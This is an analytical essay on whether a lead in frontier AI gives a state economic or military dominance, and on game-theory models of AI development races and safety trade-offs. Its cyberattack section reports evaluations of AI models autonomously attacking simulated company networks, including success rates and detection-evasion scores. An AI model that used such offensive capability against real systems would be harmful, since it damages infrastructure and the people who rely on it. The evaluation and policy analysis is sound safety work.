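Forethought finds diffusion the most convincing objection to the idea that one country could use AI to outgrow the rest of the world. AI would supply abundant mental work, but most of the world's factories, machines and manual workers are outside the United States. American companies would therefore earn the most by selling AI abroad, for example to German manufacturers. Their AI systems would teach German workers to build better robots, and the new industry would grow in Germany. To prevent this, the US government would have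 to keep blocking profitable sales by its own companies, which would take unusual coordination. Forethought concludes that a country could probably outgrow the world only with such an effort, and that the most likely case is an American-led bloc that denies AI to authoritarian states.

A single company would coordinate more easily but would start with far less. Forethought imagines a company with a monopoly on the best AI and $1 trillion of machines and buildings, against about $400 trillion in the rest of the world. If the company's capital doubled every month, it would have $512 trillion after nine months. With yearly doubling, it would have about $1.7 trillion by then. Yearly doubling was Forethought's first estimate for the period after human-level AI. Forethought later judged faster doubling more plausible, but still thinks the company is unlikely to overtake the rest of the world.

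Access to a technology doesn't guarantee that a country will keep up either. *The staggering welfare consequences of catch-up growth* notes that output per head in Mali was about a fifth of Britain's in 1800 and is about a twenty-fifth today, even though the technologies of the Industrial Revolution eventually reached Mali. A country with the same AI models as the leader could likewise fall behind if its firms used them badly.

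To dominate economically, the leader would therefore have to adopt AI quickly in its own factories, power plants and mines, and keep other countries from doing the same. A country that stayed a year ahead in research while its industry changed slowly would have little extra output it could use to dominate others. This reasoning doesn't cover military uses of AI that need only a few data centers.

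## Military and intelligence evidence: where the best model may matter by itself

A government can carry out a cyberattack or sort through intercepted messages with a few hundred specialists and a few data centers, without waiting for its hospitals and factories to adopt AI. So even if Ding is right about economic power, a state with the best model might gain a security advantage, and a lead of a few months might be long enough to use it. This is more plausible for uses that need only a small team than for those that need a whole army and the industry that supplies it.

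### Electricity and submarines

The political scientist Michael Horowitz uses his adoption-capacity theory to explain why armed forces take up new technologies at very different speeds. Every military innovation requires some money and some reorganization, and the countries that benefit are those that can manage both. Few countries operate aircraft carriers because they are expensive and a navy has to retrain thousands of people to use them well. Small drones are cheap, but an army gains little from them until it changes how its units scout and shoot, so they favor armies that reorganize easily, even poor ones. By this reasoning, a frontier lead in AI is worth most in uses that cost a lot but need little reorganization, because a rich country can start at once and most others can't afford to follow. These uses probably include codebreaking but not supplying an army in the field.

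A general-purpose technology complicates the theory because it gives armies dozens of innovations, each with different requirements. Ding and Allan Dafoe, a scholar of AI governance, therefore studied how armed forces adopted electricity. Their *Engines of Power* (2021) describes broad effects, from searchlights and field telegraphs to radio and the electric firing of ships' guns. Some effects were indirect. Britain had 154 airplanes at the outbreak of the First World War, and its factories were making 30,000 a year by the end. Ding and Dafoe credit this growth to cheap electricity, though wartime spending must explain much of it. The effects also came late. The British navy introduced electric firing in the early 1870s, but by 1914 only about half its battle fleet could fire all its guns together from one control point. The US Navy could have used radio from 1899 but took about fifteen years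 to integrate it, because senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority at sea.

Ding and Dafoe compare Britain with Russia to find out which countries benefited from electrification. The Russian military gave the first demonstration of electronic warfare in 1904, when it jammed Japanese radio signals, but Russia had no leading electrical companies. At the Battle of Tannenberg in 1914, one of the two main Russian armies had 25 telephones. The Russians also lacked the equipment and knowledge to encrypt their messages, so the Germans learned their marching orders. The Germans captured 100,000 men. To check whether Russia was simply bad at all new technology, Ding and Dafoe also look at submarines, which had few civilian uses. Russia came much closer to Britain in submarines, with 18 diesel-electric ones before the war, the best of them equal to any foreign ones. Ding and Dafoe conclude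 that a broad electrical industry mattered for electrification, while a narrow weapon needed only a small group of skilled people.

This evidence covers one technology and two countries, and Ding and Dafoe accept that a single case proves only so much. The submarine comparison is also imperfect, since Russia depended on Germany for the engines. But it suggests asking whether each military use of AI spreads like electricity or a small group can master it quickly, as with the submarine. A narrow weapon can matter sooner, but rivals can also copy it sooner. The US Navy introduced the first modern submarine in 1900, and every leading navy had a substantial submarine fleet by 1913.

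Horowitz disagrees with Ding and Dafoe about what this means for AI. He thinks that if companies continue to lead AI development, armed forces everywhere will get the technology quickly and nobody will hold a first-mover advantage for long. He allows for exceptions if the most important uses come from purely military research, or if only the richest countries can afford the computing. Ding and Dafoe reply that having some AI is different from adopting it widely, just as an army with one dynamo isn't electrified, and that countries with a wide base of AI engineers will keep an advantage. On either view, a frontier lead is worth less than it seems. A government that accepted Horowitz's view could relax, but Ding and Dafoe's view would give it a reason to join an adoption race.

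Ding and Dafoe estimated that if AI follows the timetable of electricity, its largest military effects might not arrive until around the 2050s. They wrote before ChatGPT and acknowledged signs that adoption was getting faster.

### Cyberattack

Hacking is the security use with the best public measurements. AISI built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones" and estimated that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete the 32-step attack on it, which Kimi K3 later failed to finish. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, in April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

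A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, chance alone would fairly often produce a gap as large as the one between the two versions of Mythos Preview. The newer version also completed AISI's second simulated network in 3 of 10 attempts, which is better evidence of improvement because no model had completed that network before.

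These networks were easier targets than real ones because they were small and had no active defenders, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off an alarm. The model also started with access to the network. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack weakly defended company networks on its own, but AISI cannot say how the model would do against well-defended ones.

AISI also found that models got further when given more computation, up to the largest budget it tried. Two states with the same model could therefore get different results if one had many more chips to run it on. This part of the advantage would remain after a follower's model caught up.

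In September 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra was the first model it had placed at the "Critical" level for hacking ability in its safety policy. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model reaches this level if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and develop working attacks on them without human help. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

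The security company Irregular worked with OpenAI to test GPT-6 Astra on 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares the model with an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Astra solved 86 of the challenges and Sol solved 34. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, which seems to conflict with OpenAI's claim about "many" well-protected systems, though the two companies tested different targets and may not mean the same thing by "hardened". On separate tests of evading detection, Astra scored about the same as Sol (52 percent against 51). A rival's military command network is presumably among the best-protected systems, so the lack of success on Elite challenges and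 the lack of improvement in evasion matter more for whether Astra could give a decisive advantage than its large gains on easier targets.

Leads in hacking ability have been short. Open-weight models are four months behind frontier models on AISI's short tasks, down from six to ten months at the start of 2025, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. But a state keeps any information it stole during its lead, and damage to a power station may take years to repair.

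### Cyber defense

An attacker needs to find only one weak point, while a defender has to protect all of them. After a software company fixes a flaw, every organization that uses the software still has to install the fix. AISI's main advice after testing Mythos Preview was to follow ordinary security practices carefully, such as installing updates regularly and controlling access.

Suppose 100 companies run a country's power grid, and each independently has a 99 percent chance of having installed a security fix. The chance that all of them have installed it is only 37 percent (0.99¹⁰⁰). If each has a 95 percent chance, the chance that all have it falls below 1 percent. A security agency with the best model can do little to protect the country until the slowest companies act. So defense against AI hacking also depends on diffusion, and small firms without technology departments are likely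 to be the last to install fixes. A country that leads at the frontier but adopts AI slowly could be very capable of attacking others and still be easy to attack.

A frontier lead can still help defenders if they use it in time. If rivals will have an equal model in four months, the leading country's companies have four months to find and fix the flaws that rivals could find with it. OpenAI planned to give Astra's advanced hacking abilities first to a small group of testers and then to more defenders through a program called Daybreak Blue. OpenAI acknowledged that these limits would also stop some agencies and businesses from doing legitimate work on their own weaknesses, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). The limits do little harm if those organizations would have taken a year to install any fixes, but a lot if they would have acted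 within weeks.

Governments have a stronger security reason to resist pauses in training than to resist limits on release. A spy agency can use a model that the public can't buy, so limiting release does little to reduce a government's own ability to attack. Restraint in development does limit that ability, because the agency then has no better model to use.

### Code-breaking and intelligence analysis

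Ding and Dafoe's history of slow, broad electrification also includes a case where a few people mattered a great deal. In the First World War, British code-breakers read German naval and diplomatic messages, including the Zimmermann telegram, in which Germany proposed an alliance to Mexico. Ding and Dafoe cite a judgment that radio intelligence was the single most important factor in defeating German submarines. They also write that the telegram's leak brought the United States into the war, although German attacks on shipping were another major cause.

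The British could read so many of the German navy's messages partly because it had come to depend on radio. A code-breaking advantage therefore grows as the *rival* adopts a technology more widely. Protecting messages, like cyber defense, takes many people. At Tannenberg, the Russians would have needed trained signalers and encryption equipment throughout their armies, and a few brilliant cryptographers in the capital couldn't have made up for the shortage.

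It is hard to judge from public evidence how much the best AI model would help an intelligence agency. Agencies already hold more recordings and satellite images than their staff can study, so a model that analyzes them all could be valuable as soon as one agency adopts it. That agency would still have to connect the model to its secret archives, check its conclusions and persuade analysts to use them. An older model could also do much of the sorting, and a state with better satellites might learn more with a weaker model. The advantage would be larger if an AI system found a mathematical shortcut for breaking a widely used cipher, since its owner could then read other states' messages from a single data center. This is possible, but no public evidence supports it.

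An intelligence advantage could outlast the lead in AI models that produced it. A state that can read its rival's messages has good reason to keep this secret, and it keeps the advantage until the rival notices and changes its codes. The lag of four to eight months between models does not measure how long that would take.

### Weapons research

The best model might also design weapons that nobody else has. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, distinguishes two outcomes. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue its rivals while nuclear deterrence stayed in place. A state with a "strategic monopoly" could also overturn deterrence and leave its rivals at its mercy.

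People made similar predictions about electricity. Ding and Dafoe collect forecasts from the decades around 1900 of electric rays that would destroy whole armies, and the inventor of the Gatling gun expected such a weapon to bring world peace. In the 1930s the British Air Ministry asked the physicist Robert Watson-Watt whether a death ray was possible. He thought not, and worked on detecting aircraft by radio instead. Skeptics could be wrong too. Bradley Fiske, an American naval officer and inventor who promoted electricity, wrote in 1904 that radio had no military use. This record is reason to distrust confident forecasts about AI weapons, including forecasts that they will amount to little.

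Such research can take decades to matter and then have a large effect, as radar did. Radar was based on an 1888 discovery about radio waves but became important only in the Second World War, when the American wartime research office spent $128 million of its $457 million budget on radar and radar countermeasures. By one estimate, the countermeasures made German antiaircraft guns 70 to 75 percent less effective. The Allies needed a large electronics industry to achieve this.

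Weapons also have to be built after they are designed, which can take years. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) reports that construction of the first American Columbia-class missile submarine is scheduled to run from 2020 to 2031, and that even modest changes to nuclear warheads typically take a decade.

The paper raises the concern that a defender on such a schedule couldn't keep up if AI sped up an adversary's research. But the schedule also delays the attacker. If a state has a six-month lead in AI and needs ten years to build its new weapon, its rival will have an equally good model for nine and a half of those years. The lead would matter more if AI also sped up construction, but that would require the leader to adopt AI throughout its shipyards and factories.

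### Autonomous forces

Arbel and Tokson point out that Russia and Ukraine both use drones that can identify and destroy targets without explicit human permission. Neither country builds frontier AI models. A small drone can't carry the computers that a frontier model needs, and success on the battlefield depends on having enough drones, spare parts and trained operators. The evidence from this one war is thin, but it fits Horowitz's theory, in which cheap weapons favor whoever reorganizes around them.

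An armed force can be slow to equip all its units with a system it fielded early, as Ding told the Senate. Hegseth's 2026 push to put AI into the Pentagon's systems is an attempt to speed this up, though accidents with military software show that haste can be dangerous. Software can spread faster than the electric equipment in Ding and Dafoe's history, because an army with a large fleet of drones can send all of them a better program in a day. A lead in software could then matter at once, but only for an army that had already built the fleet.

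### Could AI disarm a nuclear power?

Nuclear deterrence depends on each side being able to strike back after an attack. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that a large AI lead could threaten that ability. A state that destroyed its enemy's nuclear forces in a first strike could start and win a great-power war within hours. If the best model made such a strike possible, the state that owned it would have a decisive advantage, whatever the rest of its economy looked like.

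The attacker would have to find the enemy's weapons, including submarines at sea and missiles on trucks. It would then have to destroy nearly all of them at once and shoot down any that were launched, or else cut off the enemy's command system before anyone gave the order to fire. *Superintelligence Strategy* describes how AI might create a "transparent ocean" in which submarines can't hide, locate every mobile launcher and run an effective missile defense. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that fast autonomous weapons could knock out command systems.

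Mobile launchers are hard to track. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) discusses an analysis that assumes satellites passing over the roads every 24 minutes, together with drones and other aircraft, could track launchers in real time. A truck driving at 50 kilometers an hour covers 20 kilometers between passes, so even with better image analysis, the attacker would need aircraft that can survive near the enemy's territory to fill the gaps.

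Near-perfect success isn't enough either. Suppose an attacker has a 95 percent chance of destroying each of a country's 300 warheads on the ground or at sea, and its defenses stop 90 percent of the rest. Each warhead then has a 0.5 percent chance of getting through (0.05 × 0.10). On average 1.5 warheads reach their targets, and the chance that none does is only 22 percent (0.995³⁰⁰). To be 99 percent sure that none gets through, the attacker would have to cut each warhead's chance by a factor of about 150. The calculation treats warheads as independent, but those on one submarine survive or sink together. This raises the chance that none gets through, but it also makes a failure far worse. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* notes that even a low probability of one weapon surviving could be enough to deter an attack.

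Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House director for technology and national security, have written in *Foreign Affairs* and spoken to 80,000 Hours, a careers organization, about whether AI could undermine nuclear deterrence. They told 80,000 Hours that if it did, one state could dominate its adversaries. They think this probably won't happen, judging by the interview's title, *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence (probably)*.

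Frontier leads are short, which supports their doubt. A state would need years to build ocean sensors and missile interceptors on the necessary scale, and its rival could use those years to copy the technology, hide its launchers better or build more warheads. The exception is disabling the enemy's command system by hacking, which requires little construction, so a few months' lead might be enough. Arbel and Tokson answer that many Chinese nuclear systems, like American and Russian ones, aren't networked or easy to disrupt with cyberattacks. Even if the others were vulnerable, an attacker would have to be sure of disabling nearly all of the systems, and it couldn't rehearse against the real ones without giving itself away.

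A state can still act on the fear of being disarmed. *Against racing to AGI* argues that as a disarming attack becomes more feasible, every nuclear power has to assume it might lose its weapons. *Artificial intelligence and the future of strategic stability* examines how beliefs about technological progress affect the risks countries will take in bringing AI into their nuclear forces. Arbel and Tokson warn that a state might attack first if it thought its rival was about to gain a superweapon. Such thinking has a precedent in the early 1960s, when, according to *Superintelligence Strategy*, the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program. A government that pursues a disarming advantage therefore risks war before it has one, which makes the pursuit less worthwhile.

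### States without a frontier model

If a few users of the best model can gain a security advantage, countries that don't build such models depend on those that do. In 2026 Anthropic extended access to Mythos to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries. Less than two weeks later, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign access. The government also restricted OpenAI's newest model, but later lifted both restrictions. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy, Phillips-Robins and Tawil, 2026) uses the episode to discuss what dependent countries should do.

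The answer depends on how fast the frontier advances and on the "frontier premium", the gap between the best systems and open-source or other cheap ones. Together they give four scenarios. In "Chokepoint World", progress is fast and the gap is large, and the United States has both the motive and the means to keep the best systems to itself. The other three are "Tiered Access", "Transform or Die" and "Adopt for Advantage". The last is the world the diffusion view describes, where a country does well by using widely available AI better than others.

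Winter-Levy and his co-authors recommend that middle powers seek leverage over the supply chain in almost any of these futures, since a country that makes something the leader needs is harder to cut off. The Netherlands has this leverage through ASML. The strategy doesn't require a frontier model, but it shows that adoption alone may not protect a country's security. A hospital that loses access to the best model can switch to a cheap open one, but a cyber defense agency that did the same might miss flaws that an attacker's better model can find.

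| Domain | Does a frontier lead matter without diffusion? | For how long? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Yes against weakly defended systems, unclear against the best-defended | Months, though stolen information and damage can last | Controlled tests by AISI and Irregular; AISI's had no active defenders |
| Cyber defense | Little, because every organization has to install the fixes | Until rivals have an equal model | AISI's advice and simple arithmetic |
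| Code-breaking and intelligence | Probably, if one agency can use the model well | Until the rival notices | First World War cases; hardly any public evidence on AI |
| Weapons research | Only if the leader can also build quickly | Probably less time than construction takes | Radar, and construction times for submarines and warheads |
| Autonomous forces | Little, because numbers and training matter more | Short, unless the fleet already exists | The war in Ukraine and the history of electrification |
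| Disarming a nuclear power | Possibly through hacking of command systems, otherwise unlikely | Lasting if it succeeded | Arguments and calculations, with no direct test |

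## Game theory: how the size of the prize changes the safety racers choose

The diffusion view's argument ends with the claim that a small prize gives racers less reason to cut safety. But the prize may be large in a few fields, such as hacking, so it matters how fast safety falls as the prize grows. We can work this out for simplified races using game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. In the simplest models, a smaller prize makes racers more careful, sometimes by a lot and sometimes hardly at all.

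### The basic model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out the model that many later papers build on. In the model, n teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team's capability c is drawn at random between 0 and a maximum m, with every value equally likely. Each team chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

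For example, a team with capability 0.8 and safety 0.5 scores 0.3. It loses to a weaker team with capability 0.6 and safety 0.2, which scores 0.4. The weaker team's AI then has an 80 percent chance of causing a disaster.

A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely. Armstrong and colleagues call e the enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers losing the race as bad as a disaster. At e = 0.4 it considers a rival's win 40 percent as bad as a disaster (Bova, Müller and Harack 2021, *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*). Under the diffusion view, e is lower because a country that can adopt its rival's AI and prosper loses little by coming second.

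Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues think this is close to the real situation, because nobody knows how hard advanced AI is to build. The teams are then all in the same position and choose the same s. To find it, ask what one team gains by lowering its safety by a tiny amount ε:

- Its chance of winning rises by ε/m. Winning is worth s to it and losing is worth (1 − e)s, so each extra win is worth es, and the gain is ε × es/m.
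- It would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and those wins are now slightly more dangerous, which costs it ε/n.

At a Nash equilibrium no team gains by changing only its own choice, so the gain and the loss are equal. This gives s = m/(ne), capped at 1.

With m = 1 and two teams, the risk of disaster is 50 percent at e = 1, 17 percent at e = 0.6 and zero at e = 0.5. With five teams, it is 80 percent at e = 1, still 60 percent at e = 0.5, and zero only once e falls to 0.2. So a fall in the prize that makes a two-team race safe can leave a five-team race very dangerous.

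The result also depends on m, which measures how much skill counts compared with risk-taking. If m is 2 instead of 1, two teams choose complete safety even at e = 1, because dropping precautions does less to help them win. The value of m depends on the technology and does not follow from the diffusion view.

### What e leaves out

Because the scale runs from 0 for a disaster to 1 for a safe win, e is the prize (how much better winning is than losing) divided by how much better winning is than a disaster. Suppose a country values winning at 100, losing to a safe rival at 40 and a disaster at −100. Then e = 60/200 = 0.3. If the country comes to believe that losing is worth 80, because it could adopt the rival's technology, e falls to 20/200 = 0.1.

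But someone who thinks AI is an ordinary technology may also expect its accidents to be milder. If a disaster is worth 60 instead of −100, e rises to 20/40 = 0.5, and five teams go from no risk of disaster to a 60 percent risk. Taking more risk makes some sense, since each disaster does much less harm. So a government that accepts everything in *AI as Normal Technology* won't necessarily be more careful than one that fears both losing and accidents. In this model, governments are most careful when they believe the prize is small and the danger is great.

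### When teams know their own strength

Real racers know something about their position. If each team knows only its own capability c, Armstrong and colleagues find that it chooses safety s = c/(ne − e + 1). Weak teams take more risks because lower safety hurts a team only when it wins, and weak teams seldom win. With two teams and e = 1, a team with capability 0.8 chooses safety 0.4 and a team with capability 0.2 chooses 0.1.

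If all teams know everyone's capability, the strongest team wins, and only its lead over the second team matters. If that lead is g and the leader's safety is s, the second team must drop its safety below s − g to overtake, so winning would be worth at most s − g to it. Staying behind is worth (1 − e)s. The second team therefore stays behind as long as s is no higher than g/e, and the leader chooses s = g/e, or complete safety if g is larger than e.

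The average risk of disaster with m = 1 is as follows.

| Teams | e | No information | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.6 | 17% | 58% | 48% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0% | 44% | 19% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0% | 54% | 39% |

A smaller prize reduces the risk in every column, but with two teams the risk reaches zero at e = 0.5 only when they know nothing. Armstrong and colleagues call this the curse of too much information. AI companies know a good deal about each other, since they publish benchmark results and can test each other's products, so the last two columns are probably closer to the truth than the first.

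The middle column also shows that the prize isn't the only source of race pressure. For two teams, the risk in that column falls only to a third as e approaches zero. A team that hardly cares who wins still wants the winner to be careful, but if a strong team became more careful, it would lose to a weaker team that takes fewer precautions. So "we have to stay ahead because the others are reckless" can be a sound reason to race even for a team that wants no advantage.

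### How leaks cut both ways

When rivals can copy the leader quickly, winning is worth less and e falls. But copying also narrows the gap between the racers, and with full information safety depends on the gap divided by e. If the gap is 0.3 and e is 0.6, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5. If faster copying halves both numbers, the leader still chooses 0.5.

Copying can also bring in new competitors. When teams know nothing about each other, safety depends on n × e, so doubling the number of teams cancels out halving e. The short lags between American and Chinese models suggest that winning is worth less, but also that the race is close and crowded, so they are weaker evidence for safe racing than they seem.

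Bova and colleagues study lowering e by having companies promise in advance to give away part of any enormous profits from AI. Suppose e = 1, each company pledges half, and each values a dollar given to good causes at 60 cents. The winner's prize is then worth 0.8 to it (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6), and a loser gets 0.3 from the winner's donation. Losing is now 37.5 percent as good as winning, so e has fallen to 0.625. For two teams with no information, the risk drops from 50 to 20 percent, and with full information it drops from 67 to 49 percent. Cheap open-weight models also share out the gains, without any pledge. A company that wins such a prize may be powerful enough to ignore its pledge.

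### Races that pay along the way

In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, nobody earns anything until the race ends. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race with earnings in every round. In each round, two developers choose whether to follow safety precautions, which cost money and slow them down. They share the round's market in proportion to their speeds, and whoever finishes first takes a large final prize. A winner that skipped precautions may then suffer a disaster and lose everything it has earned.

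Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, give numbers for this game. The market is worth 4 per round, precautions cost 1 per round, and the final prize of 10,000 comes after 100 rounds, so it is worth 100 per round. Suppose also that carelessness makes a developer 1.5 times as fast and leads to disaster half the time. Each developer's average earnings per round are then:

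| | Rival is careful | Rival is careless |
|---|---|---|
| Careful developer earns | 51 | 0.6 |
| Careless developer earns | 76 | 38.5 |

Each developer does better by being careless, whatever its rival does, but two careless developers do worse than two careful ones. This is a *prisoner's dilemma*. It arises here even though a disaster hurts only the careless developer, so it doesn't require one developer's carelessness to endanger others.

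Han and colleagues assume that developers copy whoever is doing better. They call it a dilemma when carelessness spreads this way even though everyone would earn more by being careful. With the numbers above, that happens when a careless developer's risk of disaster is between 34 and 78 percent. If the risk is lower, two careless developers earn more than two careful ones, so what each wants also benefits both. If the risk is higher, developers are careful without outside pressure.

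On the diffusion view, most of AI's value in this game comes during the rounds, and little comes from the final prize. Shrinking the prize while keeping everything else the same changes the dilemma as follows.

| Final prize per round | Risks of disaster at which the dilemma arises |
|---|---|
| 100 | 34% to 78% |
| 10 | 37% to 75% |
| 1 | 45% to 68% |
| 0 | 50% to 64% |

A government that decided the prize was only a tenth of what it had feared would have nearly the same incentives as before, because a prize worth 10 per round is still bigger than the 4 from the market. Even with no prize, the dilemma doesn't quite disappear, because the faster developer still takes more of the market. An adoption race can therefore produce the same conflict as a race to the frontier.

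Cimpeanu and colleagues also model customers who find out about careless work and refuse to buy the product. If the prize is 100 per round, this hardly matters, since in their game a careless developer that loses its customers can still win the prize. Without a prize, it matters a great deal. If customers find out half the time and the risk of disaster is 20 percent, then against a careful rival a careless developer earns 0.96 per round and a careful one earns 1, so carelessness is no longer the better choice. Regulators who inspect products and publish what they find would therefore be most effective in the world that the diffusion view describes. Cimpeanu and colleagues also see the opposite danger in very long races, where developers may be too cautious about small risks and rules may have to encourage innovation.

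Han and colleagues find that copying the rival's last move, the usual strategy for repeated dilemmas, doesn't make developers more careful in this race. In a follow-up, *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (2020), they let careful developers slow down careless ones, for example by reporting misconduct or refusing to share knowledge. This can work, but it slows the careful developers too and can stifle useful innovation. Rewarding careful rivals by helping them go faster doesn't risk stifling innovation. Cimpeanu and colleagues find that the dilemma shrinks when a few developers compete with many others and most compete with only a few, so persuading a few well-connected companies might influence the rest.

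### Four situations for two states

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each either race toward superintelligence or pause to make it safe. Based on expert surveys, it assumes that racing carries a 15 percent risk of disaster. The "winner's advantage" W runs from 0 (losing is as good as winning) to 1 (the winner takes everything). A state gets 1 for a safe win, 1 − W if its rival wins safely and −C in a disaster.

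Roussel and colleagues present it as a departure from the earlier model that a disaster can cost more than a win is worth. But moving disaster to 0 and a safe win to 1 turns their numbers into e = W/(1 + C), which never exceeds 1, so the older model covers the same payoffs. What is new is that states have only two options and that one state may be ahead of the other. This produces four situations:

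- *Preemption.* Both states race, because each fears the other's advantage more than a disaster.
- *Trust.* Each state will pause if the other does and race if the other does.
- *Subversion.* The leading state pauses and the other races, because it sees a chance to overtake.
- *Safe harmony.* Both states pause because a disaster would cost too much.

Their formulas show how the size of the winner's advantage determines which of these situations arises. In the table's first case, the states are level. In the second, one state is far enough ahead to win 88 percent of the time if both make the same choice. Both cases assume states are fairly certain about what it takes to build superintelligence. The numbers are values of C, so 2 means a disaster is twice as bad as a safe win is good.

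| Winner's advantage W | Level states | One state well ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Preemption below 1.6, trust up to 8.9, then safe harmony | Preemption below 1.4, subversion up to 3.6, then safe harmony |
| 0.5 | Preemption below 0.3, trust up to 3.9, then safe harmony | Preemption below 0.2, subversion up to 1.3, then safe harmony |
| 0.2 | Trust below 1.0, then safe harmony | Safe harmony at any cost |

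If a disaster is 1.2 times as bad as a safe win is good, evenly matched states race at W = 1, pause at W = 0.5 only if they trust each other, and both pause at W = 0.2. This result is the clearest support in these models for the diffusion view's last step. Greater uncertainty also helps, because cutting corners then does less to secure a win. Doubling the uncertainty lowers the two thresholds for evenly matched states at W = 1 from 1.6 and 8.9 to about 0.8 and 2.2.

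Persuading only the leading country leaves the risk of subversion. At W = 1, the leader would match a pause by its rival however small the harm from a disaster, but the trailing country would match a pause only if that harm were more than 3.6 times the value of a safe win. If the diffusion view convinced the American government but not the Chinese government, the United States might pause while China sped up. The trailing country's beliefs about the prize therefore matter most, and it also has the most to gain from cutting corners.

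Roussel and colleagues argue that a moratorium may be closer than people assume, because experts, the public and governments increasingly worry about losing control of AI. They cite open letters, opinion polls and the summits that led to government AI safety institutes. This evidence shows rising concern, but not how any government weighs a disaster against coming second. The "pause" in their model is also mild. A paused state can still win the race, and if two evenly matched states both pause, each wins half the time, just as if they had agreed to proceed carefully. States would find it harder to accept a lasting ban, which would give up the benefits of a safe win.

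### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma

Advocates of racing often argue that if their side doesn't build advanced AI, the other side will, and that would be worse. The forum post *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* attributes this argument to Aschenbrenner among others and disputes it. If the AI race were a prisoner's dilemma, racing would be the best choice whatever the rival did, and a promise to stop would be worthless without a way to punish cheating. Abraham, Kavner and Moon study whether the race has this structure in a RAND paper, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. According to Roussel and colleagues, the RAND model includes the returns states earn along the way and their beliefs about the costs and timing of advanced AI.

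Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the race to superintelligence is a *trust dilemma*. Each state prefers mutual restraint to everything else, including winning alone, and races only if it expects the other to race. In their example, both states get 10 if they hold back and 1 if they race. If only one races, the text implies that it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Read in the usual order, their printed table reverses these last two numbers, which would make restraint the best choice whatever the rival did.)

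Let q be the chance that the rival holds back. A state that holds back gets 10q on average, and one that races gets 2q + (1 − q). Holding back is better if q is above 1/9, or 11 percent, so the states need very little trust. Katzke and Futerman conclude that inspections could be far from perfect and still work. But this depends on a lone racer getting only 2. If racing alone were worth 9, each state would need to be at least 50 percent confident that the other would hold back. If it were worth 12, no amount of trust would be enough, and the game would be a prisoner's dilemma.

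The same shift occurs in Han and colleagues' game. If the risk of disaster is 70 percent instead of 50, a developer facing a careful rival earns 51 per round by being careful and 46 by being careless, so being careful is now the better reply. But this trust dilemma can still be a hard problem, because a careful developer still earns almost nothing against a careless rival. A developer would have to be about 81 percent confident that its rival will be careful for being careful to be the better choice.

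Katzke and Futerman give three reasons for thinking that a lone racer would gain little. All three assume, as the racers do, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. First, rivals might attack the project before it was finished. Second, an advantage that large would require AI to improve extremely fast, leaving little time to learn how to control it. Third, if the project succeeded, whoever controlled the AI could dominate the winning country too, which would defeat the purpose of racing to protect democracy.

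The argument supports restraint whether AI improves gradually or suddenly. If it improves gradually and spreads, other states can keep up and no state gains a decisive advantage, a point for which Katzke and Futerman cite Ding and Dafoe's work on electricity. If it improves suddenly, racing is too dangerous. The argument is weakest between these extremes. A state might gain a few months' advantage in hacking that was valuable but not worth starting a war over, from AI that was unlikely to escape control. Racing while others held back could then benefit a state more than mutual restraint, and the prisoner's dilemma would return.

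Katzke and Futerman also give an example of when a state would race despite the danger. The United States thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10 percent risk of disaster, and that China has a 20 percent chance of building it if the United States doesn't. If a Chinese success is as bad as a disaster, the United States should build, since 10 percent is less than 20. But suppose that, on the diffusion view, a safe Chinese win is only 40 percent as bad as a disaster, and that a Chinese project also carries a 10 percent risk of disaster. The expected loss from holding back is 0.2 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.4), or 9.2 percent, slightly less than the 10 percent from building. The United States should then hold back even without an agreement, though it still thinks China may go ahead.

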